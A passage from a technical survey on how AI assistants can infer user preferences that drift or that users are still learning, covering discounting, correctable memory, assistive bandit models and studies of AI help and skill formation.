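where each v is the current value of one preference, such as whether the user likes emotional support in the form of stories or of action plans. The state stays the same from one conversation to the next unless a life event changes some of its entries. The user's reward for response r in context x is R(x, r; u_t), so the past matters to the reward only through the current state. The assistant never observes u_t. It sees the history of conversations, H_t, and has to score responses from that.

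This model does not represent what the user believes. Its users always know which response suits them, so every change in their behaviour comes from a change in what they value.

Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues sampled a sequence of user states and then had language models write six months of conversation to fit it. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five connected preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values. In one history, a restaurant owner asks for stories and imagery after a breakup. Two months and several upheavals later, she wants a confidence boost before a radio debate, and the right answer is now a three-step plan.

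The 15% comes from a study in which 160 people filled in seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way, two to five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure depends heavily on the threshold: it would be 45.7% with two points and 6.6% with four. It is also not adjusted for how often ratings move that far when nothing has happened.

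These data may not show drift. The participants were about to do something new, and a person who rates an activity differently after trying it may simply have learned what it is like. Li and colleagues mention the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who in 1977 modelled tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to accumulated experience. On that reading, the surveys measured learning, and the generator represented it as drift.

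### How well language models keep up

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. For each question, a model reads the user's whole history, about 163,000 tokens on average, and picks which of five responses fits the user best. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without the history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

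Of 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten scored below 20%. Average accuracy was 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that hadn't. All 25 models did worse on the changed preferences, but the gap is small compared with their error rates on both kinds. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from something other than change, such as finding the relevant conversations.

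The models chose the old value in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. Almost all of this excess comes from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, for which the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% for the histories written by the other two language models. The accuracy gap was similar for all three sets of histories.

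A smaller test gives better evidence that models fail to update. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old value, mentioned the life event or expressed the new value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then got 27% right and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had often failed to work out what the event implied, even when given the right conversations. By contrast, when three human annotators read the old value and what the user had said about the event, the majority picked the intended new value for 87% of 60 questions, though they had much less to read and knew which preference was at issue.

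### Discounting old choices

The simplest way to track a moving preference is to give old evidence less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time and estimate its current value by minimising

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where t is the time of each comparison, T is the present and γ lies between 0 and 1. They apply this to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to give a response than the original model was.

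With γ = 0.9 and one comparison per step, the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the estimate depends on roughly ten choices however long the record is. The table applies these weights to the writing user, who chooses the outline four times in five from session 11 onwards. It assumes the less frequent choices are evenly spread within each period.

| Sessions so far | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with γ = 0.9 |
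|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 30 | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| 40 | −0.31 | −0.64 |
| 100 | −0.52 | −0.69 |

After twenty sessions the discounted estimate has the right sign, and after forty it is close to the current difference of −0.70. However, it never becomes precise, because its standard error stays at about 0.29. For a user who had behaved like this from the start, the undiscounted estimate would have a standard error of 0.04 after 1,000 sessions. Discounting also does not help in session ten, when all the evidence still favours the draft.

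Son and colleagues split the error in the same way, into a learning part, which comes from having little data, and a tracking part, which comes from using data about a preference that has since moved. A lower γ reduces the tracking error and increases the learning error. To balance them, their theorem sets

γ = 1 − √( B / (d × T) ),

where d is the number of parameters in the reward function and B is a known limit on how far those parameters move in total over T steps. For their synthetic test, in which eight parameters change over the middle third of 100 steps, this gives about 0.94. With this choice and a fixed B, the reward lost by the trained model shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4) in the number of comparisons n, instead of the usual n^(−1/2) for stable preferences. Halving the loss therefore takes sixteen times the data instead of four.

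An assistant can't know B for a new user. The experiments suggest that γ need not be exact, since final accuracy in the synthetic test was about the same for any value between 0.5 and 0.9. When Son and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on comparisons whose labels switched from one artificial judge to another partway through, discounting beat the ordinary method by up to 20 percentage points. The advantage was largest when the switch was recent and affected most comparisons. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date of each comparison to the prompt didn't help noticeably. But all the drift was simulated, and in one set of experiments the researchers chose γ using the date of the switch, which an assistant would have to guess.

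### Forgetting only what has changed

A fixed γ discards old evidence whether or not the user's preferences have changed. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) makes the rate depend on the user's latest message. A turn from k turns ago gets weight exp(−k/τ), and τ is smaller the more similar the latest message is to something the user said before. If τ falls from 8 to 4, the weight at k = 10 drops from 0.29 to 0.08.

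High similarity is meant to signal a contradiction, since "I love X" and "I don't love X" share most of their words. But similarity is also high when a user repeats a preference. It would probably miss the conflict in Liao's motivating example, a user who once loved spicy food and now has a stomach ache, because the two sentences have little in common. The models in HorizonBench failed to work out conflicts of this kind.

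Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, object that discounting forgets too broadly. A user who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants accurate ones. Their system chooses among responses from several language models, sees the user's rating of the one it chose, and keeps a matrix A that records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. For a response with features g, its uncertainty is √(gᵀA⁻¹g). In standard methods, each new rating can only reduce this uncertainty. PEARL restores some of it whenever a prediction is further off than usual for that user:

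A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η × (prediction error)² × g gᵀ.

The added uncertainty applies only in the direction of g, the kind of response that the system misjudged. The system then selects the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + c × (user's recent average error) × uncertainty,

so it experiments more with users it predicts badly and hardly at all with the rest.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM with 1,500 users and 21 language models, after artificially reversing some users' preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL did 4.0 points better than always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points better than methods that discount everything or keep only a recent window. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the highest prediction. The benefit depends on drift being partial, and the researchers built partial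 drift into the test.

### User vectors updated from follow-up messages

Ratings are rare in ordinary use, but most responses get some reaction. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use the next message as a weak signal. Their system stores preferences as short notes, such as "when coding, include type hints", and represents each note by a vector v. It also keeps two vectors for each user, one long-term and one short-term, and uses them to decide which notes to show the language model:

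score of a note = relevance to the request + (a × z_long + b × z_short) · v.

After each response, the system searches the user's next message for keywords. Words like "thanks" count as positive and words like "redo" as negative. It computes a step

step ∝ g × (signal − user's average signal) × (v_shown − v_expected),

where v_shown is the average vector of the notes it used, v_expected is the average it would expect from its own scores, and g is a rough guess at how far the notes were responsible for the reaction. Then it updates both vectors, each with its own step size:

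z_long ← z_long + step, and z_short ← (1 − λ) × z_short + step.

The short-term vector fades from turn to turn and starts again from zero in every session. The long-term vector never fades.

Hao and colleagues ran 3,600 sessions of maths and coding with 60 simulated users. The system completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for a system that writes a summary after each session and 54.3% for one with no memory. The difference from the summary system was not statistically significant. The system ran out of turns less often than the summary system (26.4% of sessions against 28.8%), and users had to write about 7% less. Without user vectors, the same system ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033, which barely changes any score unless the note vectors or the weights a and b are large. It is therefore unclear how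 the vectors could have made so large a difference.

Hao and colleagues caution that a language model played all the users, and that simulated users can be unrealistically patient or formulaic. The simulated users also kept the same preferences throughout, so the experiment doesn't test drift between sessions. The design isn't well suited to such drift either, because the short-term vector resets at the end of each session, and signals about a new preference have to outweigh everything the long-term vector has accumulated about the old one. A newcomer who thanks the assistant for its drafts would also push the long-term vector the wrong way.

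*HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several descriptions of the user's current preference instead of one vector, and weights them by how well each predicts the user's choices. It skips greetings and other turns that carry no evidence, and it keeps introducing new descriptions so that it doesn't commit to one too early. This matters when preferences change. Suppose the two descriptions are "prefers drafts by 0.7" and "prefers outlines by 0.7", with β = 2. After the user chooses eight drafts and two outlines, the odds for drafts are about 4,400 to 1, and the user must then choose seven more outlines than drafts before the system favours outlines. If the system never lets either description's weight fall below 1%, four more are enough.

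### Memories that the user can correct

Another approach stores preferences as statements and revises them when the user objects. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), the agent first looks for a relevant preference in its memory and asks the user if it finds none. The user can correct the agent after it acts, and the agent then rewrites its memory. In the paper's example, an agent learns on the first day that Kate likes Coke. On the second day it brings her one when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she prefers coffee. The second day's correction adds a condition to a preference that still holds, while the third day's replaces a preference. An assistant that confused the two would discard a preference that still holds or keep an outdated one.

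Liang and colleagues prove that if a user's preferences switch at most K times, and the assistant updates its memory after the first error following each switch, the expected number of errors caused by switches is of order K, however long the interaction lasts. Without corrections, errors grow in proportion to the number of interactions. Asking beforehand doesn't help in their model, because the assistant asks only when it is unsure, and after a switch it is confidently wrong. An assistant that also asked occasionally when it was sure would detect some switches. In simulated household and shopping tasks where the user's persona changed partway through, an assistant that used both questions and corrections did better than one that used only one of them or had no memory.

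The guarantee requires the user to recognise every error and reveal the right action. Users can plausibly do this when their preferences drift, since Kate knows that she now wants coffee. But someone who doesn't yet know how useful outlines are will not correct an assistant that gives them drafts. The memory then keeps "prefers drafts", and the absence of complaints seems to confirm it.

Memory systems also perform poorly when users mention an event without restating the preference it changed. When Li and colleagues gave models only the ten turns that best matched the question by keyword, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than random selection would have (22.1%), because a conversation about a new job, for example, doesn't mention how the user likes to be given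 advice. Keeping the ten most recent turns did about as badly, at 42.8%. Mem0, a system that builds memories as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, compared with 19.3% for the same model reading all the conversations. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse when they took notes from the relevant conversations than when they read them directly, even though they were instructed to record any changed preference.

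### Why discounting also works for a learner

The discounted estimates for the writing user are the same whether the user drifted or learned, because they depend only on the choices. Recent choices are the better guide in both cases, so discounting is a reasonable default when nobody knows which happened.

The information that discounting discards matters more for a learner. After 100 sessions with γ = 0.9, the first ten together carry 0.0005 times the weight of one new choice. These are the sessions in which a learner explores, and the methods of Guo and colleagues and of Petriconi and colleagues depend on them. Suppose the user stops taking drafts after session 20 and takes 50 more outlines. The full record, with ten drafts and 60 outlines, gives a Boltzmann estimate of −0.90, not far from the true −0.70. With γ = 0.9, the drafts have almost no weight left and the estimate is −3.2. It falls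 by another 0.05 with every session, although the user keeps making the same choice. The assistant still ranks the outline first, but it would wrongly conclude that even a very slow outline is worth waiting for.

Discounting older evidence can also be wasteful when preferences drift. If a preference returns with every busy month, the assistant must relearn it each time, whereas it could reuse the preference if it had recorded the condition in memory.

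### Signs of drift and signs of learning

Some observations beyond the order of the choices would favour one explanation over the other.

| Observation | More likely under learning | More likely under drift |
|---|---|---|
| What precedes the change | The user tries the option they later move to | Something changes in the user's life, with no new experience of either option |
| Earlier experience | One of the options was new to the user | The user knew both options well |
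| Ratings given after use | Similar texts get similar ratings before and after the change | Ratings change along with choices |
| Later behaviour | Changes become rarer | Changes continue or reverse |

Experience is the easiest to quantify. If the value of each kind of help varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 1, a user who has tried each option 100 times can estimate the difference between them to within about 0.14. If that user then goes from clearly preferring one to clearly preferring the other, learning is an unlikely explanation. The writing user had tried only two outlines before the change, so either learning or drift could easily explain it.

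Ratings given after use help too. If the user rated the two early outlines highly and still went back to drafts, they probably hadn't yet realised that later outlines would be as good. If they rated early drafts highly and now rate similar ones poorly, their values have probably changed. Ratings are harder to interpret when the user is also learning how to ask, because better requests produce better outlines, which get higher ratings. The assistant can check for this by having the user rate an old text again, since better requests can't have improved it.

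Life events are less reliable evidence than the table suggests, because one event can cause both kinds of change. A new job may change what a user wants from a text and also require them to write their first long reports, so they learn how useful they find outlines at the same time as their needs change.

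## Helping the user learn while inferring what they want

Once an assistant has stopped offering outlines to the writing user, better inference alone cannot correct the mistake, because the missing evidence is the user's response to an outline that nobody has written yet. The assistant can get that evidence by giving the user an outline they would not have asked for and seeing what they ask for next.

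Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this idea into a formal problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Each round has three steps:

1. The user proposes an arm, going by what they have received so far and how good it was.
2. The assistant sees the proposal and decides which arm the user gets. It may overrule the user.
3. The user experiences the reward. The assistant never sees it.

The user and the assistant both want the user's regret to be low, but only the user knows how good each result was, so the assistant has to work that out from the proposals.

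If the user already knows what every option is worth, this is easy. The assistant gives them whatever they have proposed most often, which filters out their occasional mistakes. When f_i is the probability that the user proposes arm i, and f* is the same for the best arm, the total regret over any number of rounds is on average at most

Σ (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)².

A writing user who knew both options and had a β of 2 would propose outlines 80% of the time, which gives a limit of 3.5. Without the assistant, the same user would lose 140 over 1,000 sessions.

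No assistant can guarantee a limit like this for a learner. In some bandits, even a learner who sees every reward must lose an amount that grows like log T, and the assistant knows no more about the rewards than the learner does.

### How following the user can lock in a bad option

Suppose the user knows that a draft is worth 0.2. An outline is worth 1 when it helps and 0 when it doesn't, and it helps nine times in ten. The user is greedy, always proposing the option with the best average so far, and starts with an outline. One time in ten, this first outline is useless. The user's average for outlines is then 0, so they propose a draft in session two. The proposals are now tied at one each. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest proposal, it gives them a draft, and they learn nothing new about outlines. They propose a draft again in session three and in every later session,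 so the assistant never gives them another outline.

Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability in some bandits, so the average regret does not tend to zero. In the example, a user who gets stuck loses 0.7 in every later session. The assistant cannot tell that the user is stuck, because a user who really dislikes outlines would make the same proposals.

A greedy user would have got stuck even without the assistant, but the user in the running example would not have, because they still asked for two outlines in the first ten sessions and learned from them. If drafts were ahead in the count both times, an assistant that replaced each request with the most common one would have given them drafts instead, preventing the learning it was supposed to help with.

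### Exploring on the user's behalf

The fix is to schedule some exploration in advance. The assistant reserves certain rounds for each arm, and in those rounds it gives the user that arm regardless of what they propose. The reserved rounds never stop, but they become rarer. In all other rounds, the assistant gives the user the arm they have proposed most often.

For instance, it could reserve sessions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for outlines, and the session after each of these for drafts. The user whose first outline failed gets a second one in session four. If it helps, their average for outlines rises to 0.5, they start proposing outlines, and by session six these proposals have caught up with the drafts. Over 1,000 sessions this schedule forces 31 drafts on the user, who loses about 0.02 per session as a result. Over 10,000 sessions the loss falls to 0.007 per session.

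Chan and colleagues prove that this makes the average regret tend to zero for any user who most often proposes the arm with the best average so far. The assistant needs to know nothing else about how the user learns. The reserved rounds give the user enough experience for their averages to become accurate, and counting proposals removes the noise. The guarantee applies only in the long run and gives no rate. A user who had proposed drafts for a year would have to propose outlines for about another year before outlines had the higher count.

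### A poor strategy that makes a good team

People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to assist. An example involves the win-stay-lose-shift strategy, for rewards that are either 1 or 0. The user proposes the same arm again if it just gave a reward of 1, and a random other arm if it just gave 0.

This strategy works poorly on its own. If drafts help one time in five and outlines nine times in ten, the user still abandons outlines after every failure, no matter how often outlines have helped before. They end up with a draft in one session out of nine, which lowers their average chance of getting help by about 0.08 per session compared with always choosing outlines, and this loss never shrinks.

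When an assistant chooses the arms, the user's habit of switching after every failure becomes useful. The assistant knows which arm it chose last, so it can tell from the user's next proposal whether that arm gave a reward. If it gave an outline and the user proposes an outline again, the outline helped, and otherwise it didn't. The assistant therefore knows every reward without observing it, and can run the best available bandit algorithm. It treats each proposal as evidence about the last text rather than as a request for the next one. A greedy user reveals much less, because after a hundred good outlines they will propose another whether or not the last one helped.

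Chan and colleagues also put a limit on teams whose user communicates too little. With N arms, an assistant that picks a wrong arm with probability at most f must have received at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best from the user's proposals. For 16 kinds of help and an error rate of 10%, this comes to 2.6 bits. (With only two options, the formula gives a number below zero and so rules nothing out.) The user can only pass on what they have experienced, so the assistant has to let them try each option often enough. An assistant that always gives its current best guess cannot reach the lowest possible rate of regret.

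The result depends on the user following the strategy literally. A person who sees the assistant ignore their proposals may change how they make them. An ordinary rating after each text would give the assistant the same information without this problem, if the user bothered to provide one.

### Simulated users with a trained assistant

Chan and colleagues tested this with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with a fixed probability, which they drew at random between 0 and 1 for each run. Someone who knew the best arm from the start would collect about 40 on average. There were five kinds of simulated learner:

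- a mostly greedy one, who picks at random one time in ten
- a win-stay-lose-shift one
- one who uses Thompson sampling
- an upper-credible-limit learner, which other researchers had proposed as a model of people in bandit tasks
- one who follows the Gittins index, the best rule for a learner who discounts future rewards.

A sixth user knew all the rewards and made occasional random mistakes.

They first measured how much an observer loses by ignoring the user's learning. After five choices, they computed the log-density of the true rewards under the observer's estimate, where 0 means no better than the starting guess. When the observer had the right model of the user, the result was 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift, 0.94 for the Gittins learner and 0.49 for the mostly greedy learner. It was close to 0 for the other two, whose choices are noisier. When the observer assumed a fully informed user,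 all five figures were lower, and three were negative, which means the observer would have done better to ignore those users' choices.

They then trained a neural network as an assistant for each kind of user and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. Assistance reduced regret for every learner except the Gittins one. The win-stay-lose-shift user's regret fell to 3.5, close to the best unassisted learner's 3.2, as the theory predicts. The remaining gap comes from imperfect training. When the assistant wrongly assumed that this user was fully informed, the user's regret was twice as high.

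The next table shows how much total reward each user gained or lost compared with having no assistant. The columns show the kind of user the assistant was trained to expect.

| Actual user | Mostly greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
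| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Fully informed | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The assistant can mistake one kind of learner for another in 20 ways. In 16 of them, it still did better than an assistant that assumed a fully informed user, which supports modelling the user as a learner even when it is unclear how they learn. But in 11 of the 20, the user would have been better off with no assistant. The mostly greedy user benefited only when the assistant had the right model.

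The assumption about how the user learns matters a good deal. An assistant trained for mostly greedy users helped every user except the Gittins learner, and its worst result was less bad than any other assistant's. One trained for Gittins learners did badly with almost every type of user. Chan and colleagues say it hurt performance across the board, but in their table the upper-credible-limit user gained 0.74.

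Users who revealed more in their first five proposals were easier to help. Across twelve variants of the learners, the information in those proposals had a correlation of −0.82 with regret under assistance. Learners whose choices were less random tended to do better.

In another version, the assistant moved first and either picked an arm itself or let the user pick. It learned to try all the arms on the user's behalf, then watch the user choose for a while, and finally settle on the arm the user seemed to favour. It learned the first step only when the researchers trained it with a user who was still learning. A user who already knows what they want doesn't need to be shown what each arm does.

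All of these users were simulated. Each assistant also trained on thousands of runs with a user of known type, and it could use the rewards during training. Chan and colleagues name as main limitations the lack of realistic human strategies and the assumption that one choice does not affect the options available later.

### When the assistant sees only acceptances

Many users only accept or reject what the assistant offers. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender with such users. The user learns how good an item was after accepting it, but the recommender learns only that they accepted.

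Like the learners whose rules Guo and colleagues invert, the user keeps a margin of uncertainty around each average. After n_i acceptances of item i and n acceptances overall, the margin is

√( 2α × ln(ρn) / n_i ),

where α measures the user's willingness to explore and ρ can vary with their confidence in the system. They reject an item only if another one is clearly better, meaning that even the low end of the other item's range is above the high end of this one's. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence. It means that the item might still be the best, or that the user hasn't tried enough to know.

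Rejections carry more information, but early ones can be wrong. A user who has accepted only a few items has narrow margins in this model, so one unlucky experience can make them reject what would have been their favourite. The probability that the range for a given item misses its true value is at most about 2(ρn)^(−α). To bring the risk for K items down to δ, the recommender has to wait until the user has accepted about

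(1/ρ) × (2K/δ)^(1/α)

items. With two options and α = ρ = 1, this is 40 acceptances for a 10% risk and 4,000 for a 0.1% risk.

Yao and colleagues' recommender works in two phases. In the first, it recommends one kind of item until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next. It cycles through all the kinds this way, without yet drawing conclusions from the rejections. In the second phase, it always recommends the remaining kind that the user has accepted least often, and drops a kind for good the first time the user rejects it in this phase. The last kind left is its answer. Chan and colleagues' assistant learned a similar pattern through training, in which the user gains experience before the assistant relies on their choices.

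For α = 1, the number of recommendations grows like 1/δ, whereas it would grow only like ln(1/δ) if the system saw the rewards. Yao and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable. They construct two users with different favourites who, with probability at least 2δ, give the same answers until they have accepted enough items, so no recommender can tell them apart sooner.

In simulations with 100 kinds of item and a permitted 1% risk of error, the method found the favourite in all 1,000 runs, after about 20,000 recommendations on average. A leading standard algorithm, which treats acceptances as ordinary rewards, took about 27,500 and was wrong in 7% of runs. With 20 items, the standard algorithm was faster but wrong in about 5% of runs. Adding a 10% chance of a random answer made both methods worse, but a version of the method that waits for several rejections still performed slightly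 better than the standard algorithm.

With five options and a permitted risk of 10%, the method needed 737 recommendations, which is discouraging for a personal assistant because it would take about two years at one recommendation a day. However, the simulated rewards were noisy, with a standard deviation twice the gap between the two best options. A user who can judge an outline reliably after two or three tries would need far fewer recommendations.

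### Why it helps to try things separately

So far each experience has involved a single option. But an assistant often delivers several things together, such as a finished text with comments in the margin. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) gives an economic model of how such packages affect what people learn about their own tastes.

The user's true values for n goods are fixed. The experience of a package is the sum of the values of its parts plus random noise, and the user estimates the value of each part from all their past experiences by least squares, as in ordinary regression. If x is the latest package and W is the inverse of a matrix that records which goods they have had together, the update is

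new estimate = old estimate + [ W x / (1 + xᵀ W x) ] × surprise,

where the surprise is how much better the package was than the user expected.

Under this update, errors that cancel each other out can persist. Suppose the user overestimates finished text by 0.2 and underestimates comments by 0.2. On average, a package with equal amounts of both is as good as they expect, so neither error shrinks. The user can receive a hundred such packages without learning which of the two they would prefer on its own.

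A package can also make a false belief worse. Suppose the user has had finished text once, comments once and both together once. They overestimate finished text by 0.2 and underestimate comments by 0.4. The next package of both will on average be 0.2 better than they expect. The user can't tell which part was responsible, so they raise both estimates by 0.04, and their overestimate of finished text grows from 0.20 to 0.24.

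If the assistant gives the user comments alone, the average surprise is 0.4, and the user knows the comments caused it. They raise their estimate of the value of comments by 0.16. They also lower their estimate for finished text by 0.08, because if comments are worth more than they thought, the text must have contributed less to the earlier package. A single experience of comments alone therefore reduces both errors by 40%.

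Della Lena and colleagues prove that, for packages of a fixed size, the total squared error after t experiences is at least σ²n²/t, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The user reaches this minimum by trying each good alone and equally often. They also consider a provider that knows what the user has had so far but not the user's errors. To slow the user's learning, it should keep repeating the most common combination. To speed up learning the most in a single step, it should vary the goods along the direction that past packages have covered least, for example by giving more comments and less finished text than usual.

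These results describe a user who remembers everything and does regression without error. Real people may attribute a good experience to whatever they noticed most. The model also leaves out cases where things are worth more together, although an extension covers them. Even so, it identifies a weakness in forced exploration as Chan and colleagues describe it. An assistant that tries to introduce outlines by attaching one to every draft exposes the user to outlines constantly, yet may teach them very little about what outlines are worth. (Whether a provider would want the user to find out is a question about incentives, which a later section takes up.)

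### Assistance games with human participants

The assistive bandit is a type of assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. At the start, only the person knows the reward function. The assistant does best by inferring it from the person's actions while helping them. In most work on assistance games, the person knows their goal perfectly, so they are not learning what they want.

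*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger game of this type than anyone had before. The person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without knowing which of over 10^400 possible plans the person is following. Each correct block adds 1 to the score, and each wrong block subtracts 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and used these predictions to search ahead for helpful moves. In simulation, the person needed 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant placed about a quarter of the house.

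They then tested the assistant with human participants, who each built the same house several times under different conditions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

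Two models of human behaviour that assumed people act nearly optimally, one of them approximately the Boltzmann model, predicted real players' actions very poorly and built much faster than real players did. A model that combined imitation of five real players with planning predicted far better, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. The usual account of human error therefore described these players badly, even though they knew exactly what they wanted and could see the plan on their screen.

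Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how this might work for language models. One model would play a user with a written task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the task had been completed. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. But a simulated user with a complete task description again knows what they want. To train an assistant for learners, the simulated user would have to start with a mistaken idea of the task, or of what would help, and revise it during the conversation.

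The Minecraft game also measures success by how many actions the assistant saves the person, with no credit if the person becomes a better builder. This is the right measure for someone who only wants a house, but many users of assistants are also trying to get better at something.

### Help that replaces practice

In the bandit models, the user learns from whatever they receive, no matter who chose it. This is plausible for tastes, since a person can discover that they like outlines by receiving one they didn't ask for. It is much less plausible for skills, because someone who wants to write well needs practice, and an assistant that writes for them takes that practice away.

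Several recent experiments measure this loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

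The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, so weak participants could stay in the sample only if they had an assistant. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they selected participants using a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping did not.

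How people used the assistant mattered more than whether they had access to it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so Liu and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal.

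*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar pattern among 52 software developers who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library and did not finish significantly faster. Developers who used the assistant in one of three ways had average scores of 65% to 86%, while those who used it in one of three other ways averaged 24% to 39%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the more successful participants as asking follow-up questions, requesting explanations, or asking about concepts while writing the code themselves. The average for each way of working is rough because each group had so few developers.

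*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how many points people had to spend to get help. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles, and in the middle phase some could spend points to reveal an object's position. From the first phase to the last, participants without this help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those whose help required many points and 1.32 for those whose help required few. The evidence for this trend is weak, since even the largest difference was significant only at the 10% level. In a statistical model of ability, spending longer thinking before asking for help was associated with larger gains, but the number of requests was not.

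Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with help overestimated how well they later did alone. An assistant that judges its user's ability from texts they produced together would overestimate it in the same way. Similarly, Song Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that competitive programmers can produce the same output with AI whether they use it to support their practice or to avoid practising.

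These experiments are short, and most test people immediately afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that such studies don't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, and that their results vary considerably with how the interaction is designed. The experiments do still show a risk for preference inference. A reward model trained on what Liu and colleagues' participants asked for would learn to give most of them direct answers, and requests for direct answers were associated with the worst later results.

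Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the participants wanted. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and many may have had no interest in getting better at fractions, in which case taking the answer was sensible. The same request might not be sensible for a student before an exam, and an assistant cannot tell from the request alone which case it is.

### Assistance that leaves room for learning

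One reply to this objection is to restrict the assistant so that it gives hints and asks guiding questions but withholds full solutions, as the study modes of several commercial chatbots do. In a field experiment with high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths practice lowered later exam results, and that a version with such restrictions largely avoided the loss. But restrictions can discourage weaker learners and would annoy people who just need the answer, and users can get around them by switching to another assistant.

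Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left the choice with the user. In a preregistered experiment with 704 participants, people practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request, and then took a test without it. The researchers tried two ways of influencing how much help people asked for:

- Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method.
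- Some earned points for independence. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 with an intermediate result and 1 with the full answer.

The feedback multiplied the odds of requesting a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of success on the test by 1.51. Someone who would otherwise have asked for the answer half the time would ask about a third of the time, and a 50% chance of solving a test problem would rise to about 60%. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

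This is one experiment on one school skill, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts or extends to work such as writing. But it suggests that some participants had asked for answers without realising how this affected their learning. An assistant could make such mistakes rarer by giving people information while leaving every option open. The feedback may also make later choices easier to interpret. If the writing user knows that drafts leave them with less practice and still asks for one, the assistant can rule out that they asked because they didn't know this.

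## Can a mistake be told apart from a preference?

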